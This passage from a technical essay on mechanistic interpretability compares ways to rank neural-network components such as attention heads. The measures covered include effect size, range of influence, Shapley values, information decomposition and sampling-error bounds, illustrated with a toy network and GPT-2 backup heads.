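| Give G its state from a random prompt | 82% | 18 points |
| Give A a random name | 32.5% | 67.5 points |

The ranking by effect size depends heavily on the type of replacement. Turning G off always puts it in its most damaging state, while giving A a random name sometimes leaves it with the right one. If a researcher randomises both heads, A ranks first by effect size too.

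Even then, effect size and range of influence can rank the two components differently. If the gate is on for a share $p$ of prompts, randomising G lowers accuracy by $2p(1-p)$ and randomising A lowers it by $0.75p$. G therefore has the larger effect when $p$ is below 0.625, but it has the wider range of influence only when $p$ is below 0.5. When the gate is on for 60% of prompts, for example, G ranks first by effect size and A ranks first by range of influence.

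The choice of output measure can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the right answer is "Anna", and the researcher subtracts the probability of "Clara" from the probability of "Anna". This difference is 1 in a normal run, 0 if G is off, and −1 if A carries "Clara". A now has an effect of 2 and G an effect of 1. Many patching experiments use a difference of this kind, so they may rank heads like A higher even though they are measuring effect size.

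Accuracy also has a ceiling, unlike range of influence. If the network chose among 100 names, randomising A with the gate on would lower accuracy by 99 points. With 1,000 names, accuracy would fall by 99.9 points, while range of influence would rise from 6.6 bits to 10.

### Difference-making and specificity

Philosophers have a similar contrast between specificity and probabilistic difference-making, which is how far an explanation changes the degree to which we should expect the thing it explains. Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, tests whether specificity already includes it. For one state $c$ of the cause and one state $e$ of the effect, the measure of difference-making is

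$$\epsilon(c,e)=\frac{p(c\mid e)-p(c\mid \neg e)}{p(c\mid e)+p(c\mid \neg e)},$$

where $\neg e$ means any other state of the effect. Lüchinger squares this, so that positive and negative values do not cancel out, and averages it over all pairs of states.

He compared the result with range of influence for 729 probability distributions, each with one cause and one effect that had two states. The two measures tended to rise and fall together, but there were many exceptions. In both of these cases, the effect occurs 42% of the time:

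| How often the cause is present | Effect when present | Effect when absent | Range of influence | Difference-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40% | 0.0105 bits | 0.062 |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 0.0289 bits | 0.046 |

The second cause has the wider range of influence, but the first makes more of a difference. Their average causal effects are equal, because each changes the probability of the effect by 20 percentage points.

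Lüchinger suggests that difference-making and specificity can diverge because only difference-making involves a contrast. Ablation and patching scores also depend on a contrast, between the normal activation and its replacement. Unlike an effect-size score, though, his difference-making formula gives rare states the same weight as common ones and works backward from the effect to the cause. If the gate goes from being on 90% of the time to 10%, A's difference-making falls only from 0.78 to 0.68, although its range of influence falls from 1.8 bits to 0.2. G's difference-making rises from 0.60 to 0.89, while its range of influence stays at 0.47 bits.

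An engineer deciding which heads to delete to make a model smaller needs an effect-size score, because it estimates the damage from deleting a head. Controlling which name the model produces requires a head with a wide range of influence.

### What a behaviour depends on

One could defend effect size as the right measure of relevance when the question is what a behaviour depends on. On prompts that all call for a name, G has a range of influence of zero, yet the network cannot name anyone without it, so a measure that scores G at zero seems to miss something important. Lüchinger cites Oftedal's related suggestion that specificity, proportionality and stability can conflict with effect size. He concludes that the three properties may be an incomplete guide to good explanations, although he did not test whether all three together would capture difference-making.

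The defence is right about G, because a component can be essential without accounting for any of the differences between outputs.

But effect size does not work very well for ranking components that a behaviour completely depends on. If the backup head is removed from the toy network, silencing A or turning G off cuts accuracy on name prompts from 100% to 0%. The two heads tie, as would any other part the network could not do without. From these scores, a researcher could report that the behaviour depends on both heads, but not that A chooses the name and G lets it through.

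A behaviour also depends on different components depending on which alternative output it is contrasted with. The network outputs "Anna" rather than "the" because G is on, and "Anna" rather than "Clara" because of the name in A. G does not affect the second contrast, since neither of its states would make the network output "Clara". A researcher who uses effect size to measure dependence should therefore state both the replacement and the alternative output, and use the same kind of replacement for every component in the ranking.

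## Components that back each other up or act only together

A behaviour can depend on two components even though removing either one alone makes no difference. In the toy network with the gate on, silencing either the copying head A or the backup head B leaves accuracy at 100%, but silencing both cuts it to 0%.

B's range of influence is zero while A carries a name and 2 bits when A is silent.

To detect such a pair, a researcher can compare the effect of removing both components with the sum of their separate effects. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, writes this as

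$$J(i,j)=C(\{i,j\})-C(\{i\})-C(\{j\}),$$

where $C$ is the size of the change when someone removes the components in brackets. If $C$ is the loss of accuracy in percentage points, then A and B have a $J$ of 100 − 0 − 0 = 100. A positive $J$ means that the components cover for each other.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Real language models have heads like B. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described the 26-head circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. Three of its heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed all three, other heads made up for most of the loss, and the researchers listed eight of these as backup name movers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out that finding the backups required removing whole groups of heads, guided by hypotheses about what the heads did,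 and most researchers no longer do this.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In a normal run, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Without the three name movers, it is still 2.29 higher, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal activations prevents this rise, and the difference falls by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

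Not all eight backups behave like B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that only four resemble name movers, and three of those four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Another backup's effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are gone, and one head switches from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). These figures come from patching in activations from prompts with other names, so they can't be compared directly with Gong and colleagues' results.

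A behaviour can also survive the removal of a component because other components suppress it less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt. As the removals continued, backup heads contributed more, but heads that normally suppress copying also weakened, and by the tenth removal they had almost stopped suppressing it. Backup heads therefore may not fully explain why a removal causes only a small loss in performance.

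Restoring components after silencing them can reveal backups. If a researcher silences both A and B and then restores either one, accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared patching heads out with restoring them in GPT-2 small. Patching one name mover out of a normal run changed the logit difference by only 0.29, the 12th-largest effect among the 144 heads. Restoring it in a run on an altered prompt changed the difference by 2.58, the largest effect. The four backups that resemble name movers ranked between 15th and 128th when patched out and between 4th and 12th when restored.

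But restoring one head at a time misses heads that work only in combination with others. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when patched out, but between 19th and 139th when restored. The altered prompts had no repeated name, so these heads had nothing to detect. The disagreement between the two rankings depends on how much the prompts differ. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 on a task in which the altered prompt changed one word from singular to plural, and 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium.

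### Heads that act only together

Many staircases have a light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. Flipping either switch always changes the light, but you cannot tell from the position of one switch whether the light is on.

Suppose two heads, P and Q, are each active on half of all prompts, independently of each other, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is active and 0 otherwise. If a researcher sets P and lets Q vary, the output is 1 half the time whether or not P is active, so P has zero mutual information with the output. If the researcher holds Q fixed in either state, P determines the output, and their mutual information is 1 bit. The same holds for Q when the roles are swapped.

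The zero depends on Q being active exactly half the time. If Q is active on 90% of prompts, P's specificity is $1-h(0.9)$, or about 0.53 bits, even with Q left to vary.

Whether an effect-size score detects P depends on what it measures. Silencing P makes the output wrong whenever P would have been active, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. But the average output is still 0.5, so a score that compares average outputs would be zero. Silencing both heads makes the output always 0, which is also right half the time, so $J$ is 50 − 50 − 50 = −50.

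$J$ is often negative when components depend on each other, because after one is removed, removing the other does less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the nine heads in GPT-2 small that help to detect the repeated name with each of four later heads that use this information, and found a negative $J$ for all 36 pairs. But $J$ can also be negative when removing either of two unrelated components ruins the behaviour completely, because accuracy cannot fall below zero.

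P is another reason to qualify the claim by Pocheville and co-authors that causes are exactly the variables with non-zero specificity. Both B and P score zero, B because A hides its effect and P because its effects cancel out across the states of Q. They get non-zero scores only if a researcher measures specificity in one background at a time, and the background in which B has an effect never occurs in normal operation.

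### Information conditional on other components

One remedy is to average a component's influence over the states of the other components, as a researcher can over target prompts:

$$I(\hat C;E\mid Z)=\sum_z p(z)\,I(\hat C;E\mid Z=z).$$

Here $Z$ is the state of those components. Averaging over Q's two states gives P a score of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, which corrects the earlier score of zero.

B's score depends on how often the researcher silences A. If A is silent in a share $s$ of runs, B scores $2s$ bits. This is 0.4 bits if silence is one of five equally common states of A, and 1 bit if A is silent half the time. Neither share is more correct, since A is never silent in normal use.

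Conditional scores are also not shares of the output's entropy, since P and Q each have 1 bit but the output has only 1 bit in total.

The number of possible backgrounds grows very quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 143 other heads for each head studied. Even if each of those could only be on or off, there would be about 10⁴³ combinations, so researchers have to choose a few to test.

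Gong and colleagues score a head by how much its ablation effect increases when they remove a given set of other heads. In the toy network with the gate on, B's effect on accuracy grows from 0 to 100 points when A is silent, so B scores 100. The gate head G scores 0, because turning it off lowers accuracy by 100 points whether or not A is silent. The score therefore measures how much a head acts as a backup for that set, and it should not replace a measure of importance.

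The score was tested on GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers and ranking the remaining 141 heads. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score based on the normal network reached 67%. The best score measured only after the removal reached just 77%, because it also gave high ranks to heads that had been important all along.

However, the researcher has to know which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. In 12 further cases, they compared the score with how much each head actually helped the network recover. The agreement was positive in 11 cases but weak, with an average rank agreement of 0.12. The score is good at finding the backups of a well-understood circuit, but there is much less evidence that it works elsewhere.

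### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes a Shapley value as a player's average marginal effect over all possible orders in which the players could join. For component $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ components,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

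where $v(S)$ is the network's performance when only the components in $S$ are working.

Suppose A, B and G all start switched off, and a researcher switches them on one at a time. On prompts that call for a name, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% as soon as G and either A or B are on.

| Order | Head that raises accuracy to 100% |
|---|---|
| A, B, G | G |
| B, A, G | G |
| A, G, B | G |
| B, G, A | G |
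| G, A, B | A |
| G, B, A | B |

G therefore gets four-sixths of the 100 points, or about 67, and A and B get about 17 each. The values always add up to the total, so they can be read as shares of it, unlike conditional information. B also gets credit, whereas it gets none when a researcher removes one head at a time.

But A and B get the same value, even though only A controls the output in normal operation. Adding a second backup would reduce A's value from 17 to 8, although A would still do the same job.

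The choice of replacement can matter even more. With the gate held on, treating an absent head as silent gives A and B 50 points each. If an absent head carries a random name instead, A gets all 75 points and B gets none, because B never reaches the output while A carries a name, even a random one. The formula also gives every order equal weight, which is fair to players in a game but has no particular justification for heads that nearly always all work at once.

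Calculating exact values requires testing every combination of components. *Circuit Fingerprints* keeps this manageable by dividing the importance of a single head among its queries, keys and values, which takes only eight combinations. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), which studies redundancy and synergy, tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from GPT-2's name circuit. The full circuit of 26 heads would require about 67 million. Researchers can instead sample orderings of the components at random, but this gives only estimates.

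### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Shapley values do not distinguish a component that duplicates another from one that needs a partner. Partial information decomposition keeps these apart. According to *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), Williams and Beer first proposed it in 2010. It splits what two components $X$ and $Y$ reveal about an output $E$ into information that both provide ($R$, redundant), information that only one provides ($U_X$ and $U_Y$, unique) and information that they provide only in combination ($S$, synergistic):

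$$I(E;X,Y)=R+U_X+U_Y+S,$$
$$I(E;X)=R+U_X,\qquad I(E;Y)=R+U_Y.$$

None of the four terms can be negative, and P and Q each have zero mutual information with the output, so $R$ and both unique terms must be zero. P and Q together provide 1 bit of information about the output, all of it synergistic.

For A and B, the result depends on where the data come from. In recordings of normal runs with the gate on, both heads carry the output name, so the decomposition gives 2 redundant bits. It would give the same result for a head that carried the name but never affected the output under any conditions. If the researcher sets A and B to names independently, A has 2 unique bits and B has none, so the decomposition again fails to show that B is a backup.

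The researcher has to silence the heads to reveal the backup. Suppose they silence each with probability ½ and record whether the output is right. Knowing whether one particular head was silenced then gives 0.31 bits of information about this, and knowing it for both gives 0.81. The three equations have four unknowns, so they don't determine how much of the information is redundant ($R$) or synergistic ($S$). For example, $S$ is 0.5 bits if $R$ is 0.31, and 0.19 if $R$ is 0. Some of the information is synergistic in both cases, even though either head can produce the right output by itself, so redundant information is not the same as a redundant component.

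To determine the split, researchers must define one of the terms, and they disagree about how. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses a definition of unique information from 2014. Another common choice sets $R$ to the smaller of the two components' individual mutual information values, which would be 0.31 here.

The number of terms also grows from 4 for two components to 18 for three and 166 for four, so most researchers look only at pairs. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) calculates synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads in several language models, and ranks the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that ablating the synergistic heads disproportionately harms performance on complex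 tasks, which suggests that the ranking reflects the heads' function to some extent. But the ranking is based on the size of each head's output at each token, which might be the same for "Anna" and "Clara", and it describes recorded activity rather than responses to interventions.

### Searching for groups of components

A researcher can build up a group of components greedily instead of scoring every combination. At each step, they remove the component whose removal does the most additional damage, given those already removed. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared this method with testing heads one at a time. They gave five language models a website's domain name and IP address and asked for one of the two.

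The first method ablated each head separately, then used patching to test the 50 whose ablation did the most damage. It kept up to 20 heads that mattered more for this task than for three control tasks. The second method greedily built a group of up to ten heads from the 30 with the largest individual effects.

The two lists shared only three to five heads (Jaccard indices of 0.12–0.20). Kadir and colleagues report that removing the heads on either list was equally damaging, and conclude that the two methods found the same underlying signal but ranked different heads as most responsible.

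Redundancy between heads could explain this, but so could the experiment's design. Only the first method used patching and control tasks, so the lists would probably have differed even without interactions between heads. Kadir and colleagues also ran each search only once per model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but warns that the comparison changed both the ranking criterion and the search method, so it cannot isolate the benefit of greedy search.

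Greedy search would also fail on A and B. Each has an individual effect of zero, so neither would get into the initial list of 30. Even if both did, the first step would give no reason to choose either, and the search might never try the pair.

To test a method against a known answer, Tomaszewski built a small artificial system of 24 components, including three redundant pairs and three complementary pairs. In a complementary pair, both members had to work for either to contribute. A learning program observed the removal of each component and of 56 of the 276 possible pairs, as well as eight substitutions of one component for another. It then predicted the results of removals it had not observed. Tomaszewski repeated this with 20 versions of the system.

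The program was fairly good at finding redundant pairs, with an average precision of 0.54. Adding up individual effects scored 0.011, which is chance level for three pairs in 276. For complementary pairs the program scored only 0.016, and it got the sign of $J$ right 18% of the time. Direct measurement would have succeeded where the program's predictions failed, because Tomaszewski had checked that every such pair had a negative $J$. But measuring every pair takes a lot of compute, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads.

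Individual effects were enough to identify the three most critical components perfectly, as was the size of the weights. The sum of the individual effects also predicted the effect of removing an unseen pair better than the program did, with an average error of 0.004 compared with 0.027, because most pairs hardly interacted. On the redundant and complementary pairs that Tomaszewski had deliberately held back, the sum did worse, with an error of 0.054 compared with the program's 0.028. An average over all pairs can therefore make one-at-a-time scores look reliable when they fail on the pairs that interact.

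Larger groups can interact too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is working and push it towards the wrong name when it is not.

Bleher (2026, *The Tangled Web They Weave*) looked for larger groups in networks with only seven or eight internal neurons by reducing the activity of several neurons together and checking whether another neuron changed. Trained networks had linked groups of up to five neurons, compared with three in networks that Bleher had designed by hand for the same task. But networks with random weights had groups of similar size, so finding a large group does not show that the network learned it.

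## Ranking components by three measures at once

When the toy network's gate is on for 90% of prompts, the copying head A has a wider range of influence (1.8 bits) than the gate head G (0.47 bits). But G is more stable, because it can change the output on every prompt, while A can do so only when the gate is on. A single ranking therefore needs a rule for when the measures order components differently.

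Proportionality ranks descriptions of a component, so it cannot rank the components themselves. That leaves range of influence and stability. A simple stability score is the share of ordinary prompts on which changing the head can change the output. This share is 0.9 for A, 1 for G and 0 for the backup head B.

### Three ways to combine the scores

A cautious researcher could rank one component above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. By this rule, A and G both outrank B, but neither A nor G outranks the other. The result is a partial order. The rule assumes that more of each property is always better, but it doesn't require converting between bits and shares of prompts.

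The drawback is that many pairs of components may have no order. If the three measures were independent, one head of a pair would score higher on all three only a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 small, that would leave about 7,700 of the 10,296 pairs of heads unordered, and about 16 of the 144 heads would have no other head ranked above them. Real measures are probably somewhat positively correlated, which would leave fewer pairs unordered.

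Splitting one property into several measures creates more gaps in the ranking. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose judging explanations of neural networks by a list of virtues and preferring, all else equal, the explanation that has more of them. One virtue is simplicity, which can mean that an explanation mentions few things, is short, or can be generated by a short program, and these standards may favour different explanations. Specificity similarly splits into range of influence and one-to-one specificity.

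A weighted sum ranks every component. Suppose the researcher divides each score by the highest score on that measure. A then scores 1 for range of influence and 0.9 for stability, while G scores 0.26 and 1. With equal weights, A comes first, 0.95 to 0.63, and G overtakes it only if stability gets more than 88% of the weight. A researcher who uses the sum assumes that a gain in one property can make up for a loss in the other at a fixed rate, and nothing in the network determines that rate.

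The comparison also depends on how the scores are rescaled. Another common method sets the lowest score on each measure to 0 and the highest to 1. With B in the list, this changes nothing, because B already scores 0 on both measures. Dropping B, which does nothing in normal operation, changes how the other two heads compare. A then scores 1 and 0, G scores 0 and 1, and they tie.

The sum also counts the gate against A twice, because A's 1.8 bits already reflect its instability. They are an average of 2 bits on the 90% of prompts where the gate is on and 0 bits on the rest. A researcher who scores stability separately should use the 2 bits.

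The remaining option is to choose the measure by purpose. Replacing one name with another requires A, while stopping all names requires G. This option assumes that people can state their purpose in advance, and it gives up on a general ranking by relevance. It still seems the most defensible, because weighting the measures also needs a purpose to justify it. A purpose can also set a minimum for one measure. For example, an engineer can use A if a patch must work on 85% of prompts, but not if it must work on 95%.

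### Proportionality and stability as compression

There would be less to combine if proportionality and stability were really one property, as Kinney and Lombrozo argue. Saying "red" instead of "scarlet" merges states of the cause. Saying "the output follows A" without adding "when the gate is on" leaves out a background condition. Both make the claim shorter, and both may lose information about the effect. On their account, a claim is proportional or stable to the extent that shortening it in the relevant way loses little information. In slightly simplified form, the loss is

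$$L=\sum_x q(\hat x)\,D\bigl(p(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid\hat x)\bigr)-\sum_{x'} q(\hat x')\,D\bigl(p(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid\hat x')\bigr).$$

$x$ runs over the interventions in the detailed description, and $x'$ over those in the shorter one. $q$ is the probability of each intervention, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the usual distribution of the effect and its distribution after the intervention.

Their first experiment had 450 adult participants, who each read about an invented mushroom, insect or rock. The mushroom's stems were bumpy in 1% of cases in low-mineral soil and 70% of cases in soil high in minerals but low in sodium. In soil high in both, the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the group. The insect and rock versions used the same percentages. Participants then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary. For the mushroom, the short claim was that high-mineral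 soil causes bumpy stems, and the detailed claims also mentioned sodium.

According to the formula, leaving out the sodium loses 0, 0.03 or 0.31 bits in the three groups. As the loss grew, the share of people who strictly preferred the short claim to the detailed claim about high sodium fell from 36% to 21% to 10%. In a second experiment, 483 people rated the short claim separately from the detailed ones, and the share fell from 39% to 10% to 2% over a slightly wider range of losses.

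For some participants, the salt was in the water used on the mushrooms instead of in the soil. Kinney and Lombrozo count the water version as a test of stability and the soil version as a test of proportionality. They found no significant difference between the versions in how much people preferred the short claim. But the two versions had the same percentages and nearly the same wording, so the result is weak evidence that people treat stability and proportionality alike in general.

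Kinney and Lombrozo also consider whether people prefer claims about stronger causes, since the detailed claim's rating rose with the strength of the cause it described. This would not explain why people preferred the short claim when it lost no information. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo's *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* found that people favour claims about stable relationships even when overall causal strength is the same. This fits the compression account, because leaving out a background condition loses more information when the relationship depends on that condition.

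The formula can't be applied to the toy network unchanged, because it becomes infinite if an intervention rules out an output that was possible before, and setting A to "Anna" rules out "Clara". Using mutual information for each of the two sums avoids this but gives smaller losses. The 0.31 bits in the first experiment would become about 0.06.

Head A accounts for 1.8 of the 2.27 bits of uncertainty about the output and head G for the other 0.47, so a description that mentions only A loses 0.47 bits and one that mentions only G loses 1.8. A now ranks first for both stability and range of influence, so the two rankings no longer conflict. But this measure of stability no longer reflects the fact that G works on every prompt. It always gives the same ranking as range of influence, because the total is the same for both heads and the head with more influence therefore loses less.

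This happens because the loss includes all of the omitted condition's influence on the effect, even if that condition does not interfere with the cause. Suppose each of two switches controls its own light, and the effect is the state of both lights. The link between the first switch and its light is perfectly stable, but a description that leaves out the second switch still loses 1 bit. The compression account helps decide whether a claim about A should mention the gate, but it does not resolve the conflict between A and G.

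### Ulcers and microbiomes

Philosophers of biology have used the three properties to grade explanations, and have disagreed about what the grades mean. In *How Causal are Microbiomes?*, Lynch, Parke and O'Malley (2019) examined claims that the whole community of microbes in a person's gut causes obesity or affects mental health. For comparison, they began with the discovery that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach and duodenal ulcers.

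Doctors used to blame peptic ulcers on excess acid. This explanation was not very specific, because acid secretion rises with duodenal ulcers but falls with stomach ulcers. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium Helicobacter pylori in all their patients with duodenal ulcers and 75% of those with stomach ulcers.

But *H. pylori* does not score especially well either. Most infected people have no symptoms, and some people get ulcers with neither the infection nor the other known cause, anti-inflammatory drugs. The relationship is not very stable, since only about 20% of infected people in Western countries develop an ulcer. Even so, killing the bacterium with antibiotics cures ulcers, while acid-reducing drugs at best control them. Many scientists and doctors regard the cure as the best evidence that the infection explains ulcers.

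Lynch and colleagues conclude that many causal claims about microbiomes are weak or misleading by these standards. In the commentary *Problems with using stability, specificity, and proportionality as criteria for evaluating strength*, Oftedal (2020) accepts that the three properties mark relevant differences between causal roles, but objects to using them as general criteria for a strong or good explanation.

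The ulcer case partly supports this objection, because a cause with mediocre scores was an excellent target for treatment. One could reply that removing the bacterium and acquiring it are different interventions, and that removal has the more stable effect. But then each score is for a particular intervention, and the bacterium has no overall score. The same applies to A and G, because adding up each one's scores would hide that A offers a wide choice of outputs under one condition, while G offers a single choice under all conditions.

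Another commentary, Lean's *Can communities cause?*, calls the framework extremely useful but argues that a microbiome as a whole may affect its host's health through properties that emerge from its separate populations. Similarly, a ranking of single heads cannot show that heads A and B back each other up.

### Ranking under a fixed budget

Someone who ranks every head in a model to find a circuit still has to decide where in the list to stop. A high rank also shows that a head is important under the chosen conditions, which is different from how fully it belongs to the circuit. But some uses of a ranking do not require a claim about membership, because a budget determines how many components to keep.

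Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, used a ranking to reduce the computation that the language model Qwen3-1.7B needs for long texts. Ordinary attention, which they call full attention, compares each token with all earlier tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so it needs less computation but is worse at retrieving exact details. The team kept full attention in the highest-ranked heads and converted the rest to linear attention.

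To score a head, they took pairs of prompts with different answers and patched the head's activation from one prompt into the other. They held later attention heads fixed so that those heads could not compensate. The score is the share of the difference between the two prompts' results that the patch produced. They also measured each head's effect through the heads that this test had identified, and combined the results as

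$$s_h=\max\bigl(\text{direct effect}_h,\ \text{effect through other heads}_h\bigr)\times\kappa_h,$$

where $\kappa_h$ is the share of retrieval tests on which the head scored at least 0.01. They then rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 and averaged them equally with similar scores for general ability.

The factor $\kappa_h$ is a rough measure of stability across tests. Because it multiplies the effect, a completely unstable head scores zero however large its average effect. The factor also has a cut-off, so a head that scores 0.009 on every test gets zero.

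With a budget of a quarter of the 448 heads, Tan and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which 112 to keep. After retraining the converted models, they measured accuracy at finding single facts in texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, and on hard reasoning tasks:

| Heads that kept full attention | Retrieval | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The same positions in every layer | 62.6% | 28.7% |
| Random heads from the whole model | 33.0% | 26.2% |
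| The highest-ranked heads in each layer | 65.2% | 31.9% |
| The highest-ranked heads in the whole model | 81.7% | 31.7% |

The ranking was clearly useful, but retrieval did not depend on all 112 heads it selected. Under the paper's threshold of 0.01, only 29 heads were critical to retrieval, and the paper classed 407 as replaceable. At least 71 of the 112 must therefore have been replaceable for retrieval and were included because the budget had room for them, though some may have mattered for general ability.

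Strictly following the ranking worked less well with a smaller budget. The 56 top-ranked heads gave a retrieval accuracy of 58.1%. Reserving at least one place for each layer and filling the rest by rank raised accuracy to 81.0%, so scores for single heads did not identify the best set of heads. These figures probably contain some noise, because strict ranking did slightly better with 10% of the heads than with 12.5%.

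### When several circuits pass the same test

Another problem for membership is that several different circuits can meet the same standard. A ranking might help with this too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit in it with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, the neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

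Méloux and colleagues repeated the search in other small networks. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

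All these networks are much simpler than a language model, so the numbers may not carry over. But the problem also arises outside exhaustive searches of tiny networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research teams whose explanations of the same model both appeared valid, although their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

In the toy network, three circuits reproduce the behaviour on prompts that call for a name: A with G, B with G, and all three heads together. The first two tie for smallest. Ranking the heads by range of influence avoids this tie, because each head gets one score and A's is higher than B's.

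The researcher still has to choose a measure, a type of replacement and a set of background conditions, and different choices can give different rankings. For example, the Shapley values of A and B are equal or far apart depending on the type of replacement. A ranking also does not help to choose between interpretations of a circuit, since two researchers could agree on every head's score but disagree about the algorithm the heads carry out.

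It may be possible to use the variety of circuits by counting how many contain each component. In the toy network, G is in all three circuits, and A and B are each in two. The count gives a graded score for how hard a component is to do without, but it ignores that only A controls the name in normal operation.

### When a difference between two scores exceeds sampling error

Two heads may differ in rank only because of the prompts that a researcher happened to use. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score as an estimate of an average over a stated range of prompts and interventions, and calculates how far the estimate could be from the true average. If each run gives a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound on the error is

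$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true average lies outside the interval. With 1,000 runs and a 5% chance, the margin is 0.043 either way.

To compare two heads, a researcher should test both on the same prompts and average the differences. Some prompts give every head a high score, and pairing removes much of this variation. Suppose each head's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the two heads' scores have a correlation of 0.9. With 400 prompts per head, the standard error of the difference is about 0.007 if both heads are tested on the same prompts and 0.021 if they are tested on different ones. A difference of 0.03 would be convincing with the same prompts but could easily be due to chance with different ones.

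A difference between two scores exceeds sampling error if its interval excludes zero, but whether it does can depend on how the researcher calculates the interval. Asiaee compared two simplified versions of an image network, whose scores differed by 0.033. A simple bound gave a margin of 0.067, so the versions might have been equally good. Another method gave a margin of 0.016, which puts the difference between 0.017 and 0.049.

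The method with the smaller margin is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against each candidate value for the true average. If a candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, so the interval excludes any candidate against which the gambler has done so. It excludes wrong candidates sooner when scores vary little. The guarantee holds even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look convincing, which would invalidate an ordinary interval.

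Ranking many heads requires wider margins of error, because some differences will look real by chance. If all the heads in GPT-2 small were equally important, testing every pair separately with a 5% error rate would produce about 500 false differences. A simple correction divides the 5% among the 144 heads. With 1,000 runs per head, this increases the margin from the simple bound from 0.043 to 0.066, so the order of two heads is secure only if their scores differ by more than about 0.13. A researcher could report heads with closer scores as an unordered group.

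Tan and colleagues' results also suggest reporting groups of heads rather than exact ranks. Their ranking from only six samples had a correlation of 0.92 with a ranking from 32, so the order was broadly reliable. But when they changed the length of the text, individual heads changed rank while the top group stayed much the same.

Asiaee's method applies directly to effect-size scores and interchange intervention accuracy, both of which are averages over runs. Range of influence across all prompts is not such an average, but a researcher can calculate it for each target prompt, using the same source activations every time, and average the results. A would score 2 bits on each prompt where the gate is on and 0 where it is off, and dividing by 2 puts the scores between 0 and 1. The method also applies to the share of prompts on which a head has any influence.

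These intervals do not cover errors from choosing an unsuitable measure. In a test that replaced about half of the internal units, Asiaee found a fidelity of 0.674 by counting how often two networks disagreed and 0.578 with KL divergence. The intervals did not overlap, so more tests would not have made the two results agree.
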